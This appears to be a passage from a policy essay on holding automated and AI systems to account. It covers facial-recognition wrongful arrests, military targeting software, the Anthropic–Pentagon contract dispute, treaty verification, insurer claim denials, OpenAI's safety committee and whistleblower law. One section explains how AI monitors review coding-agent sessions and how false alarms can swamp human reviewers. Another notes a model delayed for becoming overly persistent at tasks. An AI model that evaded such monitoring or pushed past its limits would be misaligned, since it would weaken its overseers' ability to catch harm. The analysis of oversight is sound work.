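In April 2026, *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* (Yu and Wessler) listed 14 people whom American police were known to have wrongly arrested after a false match. Yu and Wessler are lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents several of the victims. Their list shows that simple checks would have cleared these people. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. Social media posts placed her in Oklahoma at the time of the frauds.

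The true number is probably higher, because police have routinely used face recognition without telling defendants (Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*). A defendant who doesn't know about the match cannot contest it. The ACLU's list also omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

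Officers can also follow the wording of the policy and still arrest the wrong person. Software that searches millions of photographs for a similar face often finds an innocent lookalike. If police then put that person's photo in a lineup, the witness may well choose it, because the other photos look less like the culprit. Officers now have a match and a witness identification, but the identification depends on the match. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed lineups of this kind.

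Under Orlando's written policy, a facial recognition match is only a lead. Yet after the software matched Beau Burgess to a decades-old mugshot, officers put him in a lineup, and a hotel employee picked him out (Right on Crime's *When technology gets it wrong*). An effective rule has to require evidence that the software could not have influenced, such as phone location data or fingerprints.

When several public agencies are involved, each can blame another. When a man sued over his arrest by police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, the sheriff's office that had supplied the facial recognition match replied that the police had misused it (Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*). In Britain, an official evaluation found that the police's national face-matching tool was, in some circumstances, more likely to wrongly match Black and Asian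 people than white people. Police and crime commissioners said there was no evidence that this had harmed anyone, "more by luck than design". Gould (2026), in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested*, disputes that there was no evidence of harm, on behalf of a man whom police arrested after a false match.

American courts may soon make the departments' own policy a constitutional rule. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit go ahead, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)). Osorio has not yet won the case, but the judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which often protects officials from paying damages. If other courts agree, officers will have a personal reason to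 look for more evidence.

### Detroit's settlement

Detroit had most of the usual safeguards on facial recognition in February 2023, but they did not prevent its police from arresting Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for carjacking. The police department's 2019 policy said that a facial recognition match could never be the only basis for an arrest, required a supervisor to approve each match, and made the department report weekly to the civilian Board of Police Commissioners.

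Robert Williams, whom Detroit police had wrongly arrested in 2020, settled his own lawsuit in June 2024. The city paid him $300,000 (White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*) and accepted rules far more precise than the old policy. The settlement, attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), supplies all five links:

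| Link | What the settlement provides |
|---|---|
| Duty | No arrest on a match alone, or on a match plus a lineup; no photo lineup without independent evidence against the suspect |
| Record | A signed report on each match, attached to any warrant request, that lists flaws in the photo; weekly and annual reports to the board |
| Checker | Two examiners and a supervisor for each match; two commanders before any arrest; an audit of past cases |
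| Authority | A federal court, until June 2028 |
| Consequence | Court orders and possibly legal costs for the city; dismissal for officers who break the policy |

The city also agreed not to weaken these protections for four years, whereas an AI company can rewrite its safety framework when it becomes inconvenient.

Detroit police ran 100 face recognition searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025 (Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*). The settlement probably caused much of the drop, although the police chief had already announced tighter rules in August 2023, after Woodruff sued. Fewer searches don't necessarily mean better investigations. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on how often face recognition has led to an arrest or conviction, so nobody can calculate how many wrongful arrests the rules prevented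 or how many crimes they left unsolved.

That gap also weakens the weekly reports. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) for mid-September lists the number of searches, the crimes and the leads, and states that no search had violated policy that year. But the most harmful violations happen after the search, when an officer arrests someone without other evidence. A weekly count of improper searches could stay at zero while such arrests continued. The settlement's audit, for which the department's own civil rights division was responsible, examined whether officers had such evidence for arrests from 2017 to August 2023. A spokesperson confirmed in 2026 that the audit was complete, but the department did not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings.

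### What forced correction

| Case | How long the practice lasted | Who forced a change | Part played by published information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | More than 4 years | Claimants and legal aid lawyers, in court | Small; the crucial tribunal rulings were unpublished |
| Dutch childcare benefits | At least 7 years | Parents, journalists and members of parliament | Large, but mostly documents the tax office had not volunteered |
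| SyRI | More than 5 years after the law passed | Campaigners, in court | The lack of it helped decide the case |
| Detroit face recognition | About 7 years | A wrongly arrested man and the ACLU, in court | Let outsiders count searches before and after the settlement |

Most of the enforcement came from lawsuits, but they are a poor way to catch errors that are small for each victim. It makes no sense to spend A$50,000 on lawyers to fight a A$2,000 debt. The Australian, SyRI and Detroit cases all depended on legal aid or campaign groups, which can take only a few cases. An agency can also settle with the few people who sue and keep treating everyone else as before.

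Published information was most useful when someone with power could act on it. Dutch members of parliament could confront ministers with journalists' documents, and a federal court can act if Detroit breaks the rules it agreed to. No comparable body can act on most entries in the inventories and registers. Legislators could change this by making registration a condition of use, so that a claimant could have a decision set aside if the agency used an unlisted system or omitted required risk information. This would give agencies a reason to complete their entries before a reporter or an auditor asked.

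The Robodebt rulings suggest that when a tribunal finds an agency's method unlawful, the agency should have to publish the decision and either appeal within a fixed period or stop using the method altogether. If Australia had had this rule in 2017, the department could not have quietly cancelled individual debts while its computers raised thousands more.

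## Military and intelligence uses, and promises between states

The Dutch tax office notified the parents it accused of fraud by letter, but someone whose phone calls an intelligence agency sorts with AI usually never learns of it, and a person killed in an air strike cannot appeal. Military and intelligence agencies therefore rarely face the kind of lawsuit that ended Robodebt and SyRI.

Secrecy also removes most of the public record. The American inventory of AI uses leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and the EU AI Act does not cover systems used only for defence or national security. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew how a system picks targets could learn to evade it. Combat also leaves less time for human review. A ship's crew may have seconds to respond to an incoming missile, so requiring a person to approve each shot could get the crew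 killed. If a state breaks a promise to other states, usually no outside body can compel it to comply. The International Court of Justice, for example, can hear disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Pentagon must design such weapons so that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapons must also pass rigorous tests under realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before the armed forces use them. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review if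 the military need is urgent.

The directive does not define "appropriate", as the Arms Control Association noted of both versions. The vagueness is deliberate, because American officials think the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. The phrase has been central to the US position in United Nations talks, according to a copy of the directive annotated by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank.

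Many other governments prefer "meaningful human control". Dozens of countries and the International Committee of the Red Cross support a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that lack such control, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023).

Suppose an army launches a drone that circles over a ten-kilometre square for two hours and attacks anything it classifies as a tank. Under the directive, a commander could exercise appropriate judgment by studying the drone's test results and then choosing the area, the time and the type of target. Nobody would have to approve each strike. Advocates of meaningful control usually want a person to understand the circumstances of an attack and be able to stop it. If a tractor that looks like a tank drove into the square an hour after launch, their rule would require someone to be able to notice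 the mistake and call off the attack.

American diplomats reply that judgment matters more than control, because a soldier can have complete control of a weapon and still use it recklessly. That is true, but control is easier to inspect. An inspector can test whether an operator sees what the drone sees and whether the abort button works, but to test whether judgment was "appropriate", she would need to know what the Pentagon considers appropriate for that weapon.

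*New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, points out that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so software that only recommends targets to an officer would probably fall outside it, even if the officer approved each recommendation within seconds. A December 2024 law gives Congress some institutional oversight by requiring the Pentagon to report to it every year on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys.

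### Target selection in Gaza

The most detailed published account of software that recommends targets concerns Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, that the Israeli army was using a system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack. Abraham's sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

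They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The army had checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 10% were wrong, then allowed officers to rely on the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure that the person was a man.

If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it did not belong there. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have gone through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Checking that each person was a man would catch the software's mistake only if it had picked a woman. It would miss a man who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old phone, two of the errors the sources described.

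The army denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. But in a 2023 lecture, an officer who led AI work in the army's signals intelligence unit had described a machine-learning tool for finding members of Hamas. The lecture casts doubt on the army's claim that it uses no such system, but it is not evidence about how long reviewers spent on each name.

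The 20-second figure is one anonymous officer's recollection, and other units may have been more careful. The Guardian also published the six officers' accounts, but it received them from Abraham, so its report does not independently confirm them. The army's statement and the officers' accounts could both be accurate if the rules required an independent check and officers under pressure skipped it. The system's logs could show how long each file was open and how often officers rejected a name, but the army holds those logs, and no outside investigator is known to have examined them.

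### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can write limits on military use into its contract, which gives at least one outsider a right to object. The largest test of such limits began in 2025. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

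According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

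On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On 4 March, a day after the formal designation, the official negotiating for the Pentagon emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

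Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results:

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September 2026, for the government, 2–1 |
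| Main reason | The government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism | Anthropic had refused a contract term the Pentagon thought essential |

The difference in wording probably mattered, because it is harder to call an American supplier an adversary than to argue that "any person" might disrupt a system. The judges also interpreted the same events differently. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied partly on a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. The San Francisco court found it undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

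The Washington ruling leaves the Pentagon's ban in place, so military contractors can't use Claude for Pentagon work. They can use it for other customers, as MeriTalk explained when the courts first split in the spring. The San Francisco ruling protects Anthropic's work with civilian agencies, though Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the judges will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

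### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Trump's order. It said it had the same two limits as Anthropic and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract language it published allows the model to be used for all lawful purposes. It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires human judgment and does not mention control as a separate condition. The clause may therefore add very little to what the Pentagon already prohibited.

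OpenAI said that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limits by rewriting the directive. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. The word "intentionally" leaves room for dispute if an agency gathers Americans' messages while pursuing a foreign target.

OpenAI also relies on technical safeguards. It runs the models in the cloud instead of handing them over, checks their use with its own classifiers (programs that flag forbidden requests), and involves staff with security clearances. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called this safety layer "safety theater". Outsiders can't judge who is right because the full contract and any record of what the classifiers have flagged are secret.

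### What a supplier can see and do

Once Claude runs on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. The military version includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore described the two limits as purely contractual. The Pentagon initially justified the designation by warning that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, but later dropped that argument. The evidence that Anthropic couldn't sabotage the military also shows that it couldn't have detected a breach of its own terms.

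A supplier with cloud access would see more, but seeing a request does not reveal its purpose. If an analyst asked a model to match phone numbers to home addresses, the request would look much the same whether the numbers came from a foreign intelligence operation or a protest in Chicago.

Microsoft's experience in Israel shows that a supplier can learn of a breach through press reports. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence of misuse, while admitting that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. After the reports, it examined its own business records, found support for parts of the story, and cut off some of the unit's services in September. It could do this because the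 unit was renting Microsoft's computers. If the unit had run the software on its own servers, Microsoft would have had fewer records to examine and no services to cut off.

A supplier that discovered an agency breaching its contract on a classified network could refuse to provide its next model, but the agency could keep using the old one. The supplier could also sue, but American courts mostly award money for broken federal contracts and seldom order the government to stop. Secrecy can also prevent a ruling. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), a dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when state secrets prevent a court from deciding a contract claim properly, the court should leave both sides where they were before the lawsuit.

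The remaining option is to train the model to refuse, which would largely enforce a limit even where the company could not monitor use. But the D.C. Circuit counted such built-in restrictions as evidence of risk, noting that they had stopped Claude from doing tasks government users wanted. One known case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. If the ruling stands, a supplier that builds its promises into a military model gives the Pentagon a legal reason to exclude it.

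### The case for "all lawful uses"

The government's supporters object to private companies having any say in military decisions. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut a programme's funding, but neither can remove Anthropic's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a vendor that can withhold critical technology or put conditions on it creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. A commander can't base plans on a tool that may refuse an order, or on a contract whose meaning the supplier might dispute during a battle. The Pentagon's negotiator said that Anthropic's leaders had once suggested that the Pentagon call them in real time for permission to make an exception.

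The argument doesn't depend on whether Anthropic's two limits are wise. Another supplier might forbid using its model to defend Taiwan, for example, or to support a war that the supplier's owners opposed. The appeals court's majority wrote that the president and the secretary of war "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

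This is a strong reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Anthropic had offered to help it do, but a much weaker reason to punish a company for declining to sell on the Pentagon's terms. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (*Law360's Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

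Limiting AI to "lawful" uses also protects people only as well as the law does. American agencies can buy location data from commercial brokers without the warrant they would otherwise need, and AI makes it easy to combine such data into a profile of almost anyone. Congress could prohibit this for every supplier at once, with more democratic authority than a company's terms of service. Until it does, terms that allow "all lawful uses" leave the decision largely to the agencies that want to use the data.

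### What states can check about each other

Promises between states don't even have a court that might rule for the weaker side. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's command systems to confirm that humans have that control. The Paris Call sets no common limits on risk, so inspectors have nothing to measure.

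A treaty limiting the training of frontier models would be easier to check, because training needs many chips and a lot of electricity. If each chip and its cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, a site with 100,000 chips uses 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. A site that size needs large power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, and inspectors could also visit it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as feasible today, although it takes many people and can't provide continuous monitoring.

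*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared computing follows the rules and checking that no undeclared computing exists. Because counting chips would not show what they were doing, inspectors at declared sites could record the data passing between chips, or rerun part of the training on a separate computer that both sides trust and compare the results. Power meters could show whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity used. These methods could in principle confirm a state's claim without revealing its model to a rival.

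Baker and colleagues think states could eventually have six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Three use chips or monitoring devices, and the others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. But many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them, and until the research advances, a determined state could probably get around them. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The study covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months, and Baker and colleagues warn that verifying compliance with a technical rule does not prove that the rule makes anyone safer.

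Hidden data centres are a harder problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes them as so difficult to find that it recommends tracking the chips instead. A state might put a data centre under the sea, for example, and *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether others could detect one.

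*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of verification proposals. Six would use satellites and five would monitor power consumption. It also raises the question of whether such measures would still work as the amount of computing worth controlling shrinks. If better algorithms let a developer train the same model with a tenth of the computing, the 100,000-chip site could shrink to 10,000 chips and 14 megawatts, which is easy to hide in an industrial park. Limits on AI research itself would be even harder to check, because developing a new algorithm may take only a few researchers and a modest number of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help, including ways to look for covert projects.

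These methods would do little to verify a promise about how armed forces use AI. A state can copy a trained model onto a portable drive, and the same model can summarise medical records or intercepted phone calls. An inspector could count a country's drones and confirm that each one waits for a human to approve its targets, but a software update could remove that step the next day without any change visible from outside.

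Even reliable verification doesn't force a state to comply. In 1992 international inspectors found evidence that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it had declared. When they asked to see two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision, but withdrew in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

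## Can a company's own staff hold it to its commitments?

Whistleblowers can expose a company that breaks its commitments, just as they might alert a state that a rival has broken a treaty. Employees may see a skipped test or a rushed review long before an auditor or a court does, but the company pays them, sets their workload and can dismiss them.

### Doctors who sign refusals

American health insurers have long had a check like this. In many states, a doctor working for the insurer must review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported on internal documents from Cigna, which covers or administers health plans for 18 million people. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment through a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The system let them reject claims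 without opening the patient's file, so they would have missed anything in it that justified the treatment.

Cigna said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine procedures, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. This makes the refusals less dangerous, but patients can still face an unexpected bill. Cigna's account also doesn't explain how a doctor can review a claim in 1.2 seconds. Cigna members sued in California in 2023, arguing that state rules entitled them to a "thorough, fair, and objective" review, according to The Hospitalist.

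Cigna's doctors also had little time for the cases they did open. A later ProPublica article described company dashboards from early 2022 that listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Debby Day, then a medical director at Cigna, recalled colleagues telling her they could not do a good job in that time. Cigna says it expects its doctors to review cases thoroughly and independently.

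The lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with about six million earlier ones to estimate how many days of care the patient should need. Gene Lokken, aged 91, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the tool set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. For a predicted 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. Staff who missed the target risked discipline, so they had a strong reason not to use any discretion they had.

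UnitedHealth has said that the suit has no merit and that the tool does not make coverage decisions but helps staff tell families and carers what care a patient may need. The plaintiffs say that patients won about 90% of their appeals but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The 90% figure covers only refusals that were appealed, though some headlines have wrongly called it the tool's error rate. If 1,000 patients receive a refusal and two appeal, those two probably have unusually strong cases, so their success is weak evidence about the other 998.

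In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but let the contract claims proceed. The company's plan documents had told patients that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, so patients could argue in court that relying on software instead breached their contract. By late September 2026 the case was still pending, and UnitedHealth had been forced to hand over internal information. Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, notes that Humana faces a nearly identical suit and that the Cigna case also continues.

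### OpenAI's safety committee

Frontier developers also rely on people inside the company to stop bad decisions. At OpenAI, the most powerful of these people sit on the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024 with four leaders, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, who would have been reviewing his own decisions. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

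The committee gained a firmer legal basis in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social mission as well as shareholders. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and a stake of about 26%, then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Attorney General Bonta, who supervises charitable assets in California, agreed not to object to the change. In return, OpenAI accepted the terms in California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which include these:

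- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
- The safety committee belongs to the nonprofit and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
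- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. Within a year, at least one other director must also serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

OpenAI can rewrite its safety framework whenever it likes, but it can't withdraw from the memorandum without the attorney general's consent. Either party can take a dispute to San Francisco Superior Court, but the memorandum gives employees, customers and campaigners no right to enforce it. It also sets no penalty, so the attorney general would presumably ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. Delaware's attorney general secured similar terms, including advance notice of significant governance changes (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

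The attorney general has limited oversight of the safety committee's work. OpenAI must notify him before materially changing the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not say that Bonta can block the change. His office is entitled to meet senior company staff every quarter and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year, but the memorandum does not provide for meetings with the safety committee. Bonta can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review major corporate changes, such as a sale of control, but not decisions to release a model.

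### What the committee has done

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics who follow the restructuring, counts this as compliance but points out that the public doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in.

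The coalition found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, and all its members are part-time directors. The contract that gives the committee its approval right is secret, so outsiders can't tell which decisions count as "safety and security". Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. They have to ignore profit when they discuss a model's safety but consider it when they discuss the budget. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

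It is also unclear whether the committee knew of the problems that led to the Hugging Face attack. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked Altman when the committee had learned of the breaches and whether OpenAI had ever rejected the committee's recommendations. He wanted answers by 24 September, but no public reply is known. The California Attorney General's November lawsuit names both the company and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants, but it relies on unfair-competition and nuisance law and may never test the memorandum in court.

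OpenAI appears to have met the deadline for appointing a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who led alignment work at OpenAI until 2021, to its board and the safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. Christiano also advises the US government centre that evaluates frontier models, where he has recused himself from all model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI.

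Staff below the board have less legal backing. OpenAI's older safety framework makes an internal staff group, the Safety Advisory Group, responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain says the newer framework leaves out the group's role. If so, OpenAI could overrule or bypass the group without violating the framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. An automated news summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents says OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups (OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026)).

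Staff can still change decisions without such backing. On 28 September OpenAI delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model because its own researchers had raised concerns. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI gave up some time in a competitive market, so the decision is good evidence that managers sometimes listen. But they were also under unusual outside pressure, with several attorneys general demanding records and a White House meeting on AI safety the next day. Managers may not respond the same way to similar concerns when there is less outside pressure.

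### Monitoring more agents than people can read

Staff can object only to what they know about, and AI agents now produce far more work than people can read. Anthropic searched some 481 million transcripts for security incidents. At a minute per transcript, one person would need about 4,000 working years to read them all. An agent's work can also be hard to judge one piece at a time, since a harmless-looking command may matter only because of what another agent did an hour earlier.

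Developers therefore use AI to monitor AI. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that reviews an agent's session after it ends. The system checks the agent's tool use and written reasoning for conduct that conflicts with the user's intent or the company's rules, and sends suspicious cases to people. Because it runs afterwards, the review can help staff investigate harm but can't prevent it. OpenAI also tests models in closed environments and uses safeguards that block some actions (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*).

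This arrangement gives human reviewers a caseworker's problem on a larger scale. Suppose agents complete 100,000 sessions in a day and 10 involve serious misconduct. A monitor that catches 80% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would send reviewers 8 real cases and about 1,000 false alarms. At five minutes each, the 1,008 cases would take 84 hours to review, and only one in 126 would be real. A reviewer might well stop expecting to find anything. The company could reduce the false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but then more than two of the bad sessions would probably go unreviewed.

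METR's October 2026 review of OpenAI's monitoring found gaps, and OpenAI has since widened its coverage. In November, OpenAI began letting four outside organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Outside assessors help because employees who rely on a monitor can't easily learn what it misses. The assessors could plant examples of misconduct among real sessions and count how many reach a human reviewer and how many the reviewer recognises.

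### Whistleblower protection

An employee who finds that the company has ignored a warning may have a lot to lose by reporting it. Much of an AI researcher's pay comes in shares, and until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after press reports. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because they protect reports of illegal conduct and many AI risks were not yet illegal.

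SB 53 partly fills that gap. It protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act or, even if no law has been broken, a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. A developer may not punish them for such a report or use a contract to prevent it.

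Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally. The company must send the person who reported a problem monthly updates on its investigation, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. At OpenAI, the quarterly reports could give directors information that managers had not passed on.

Most employees of an AI company do not assess catastrophic risks, so they have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or to a manager. SB 53 makes this older law more useful by making it illegal for a company to break its published safety framework.

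| Who makes the report | What they report to the attorney general | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tester | The company skipped a test its framework requires | SB 53 and the general law |
| Safety tester | A specific, substantial catastrophic danger, with no law broken | SB 53 |
| Software engineer | The company skipped a test its framework requires | General law |
| Software engineer | A specific, substantial catastrophic danger, with no law broken | Neither |
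| Outside contractor | Either | Neither |

The software engineer can safely report a skipped test as a breach if the company's framework promised that specific test, but if it promised only "appropriate" testing, she may struggle to show reasonable cause to think that anyone broke the law. Vague commitments therefore weaken staff protections as well as the state's case. Neither law protects someone who goes to a journalist instead, although the press has uncovered several of the failures that regulators later investigated.

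An employee who suffers retaliation under SB 53 can ask a court to stop it and can recover legal fees if she wins. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. This burden of proof helps employees because employers rarely write down that they dismissed someone for complaining. But SB 53 offers whistleblowers no reward, whereas the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so even a 30% reward would be only $300,000, which may be much less than the value of the shares a senior researcher would give up.

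Federal law has no equivalent for AI. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill would protect employees and contractors in every state who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the failure broke no law. Someone dismissed for reporting could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and an employer could not make staff sign these rights away. The bill seems less controversial than rules on the models themselves because it would not require tests or delay releases, but it faces the same deadlock in Congress as other AI legislation.

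### The 2026 resignations

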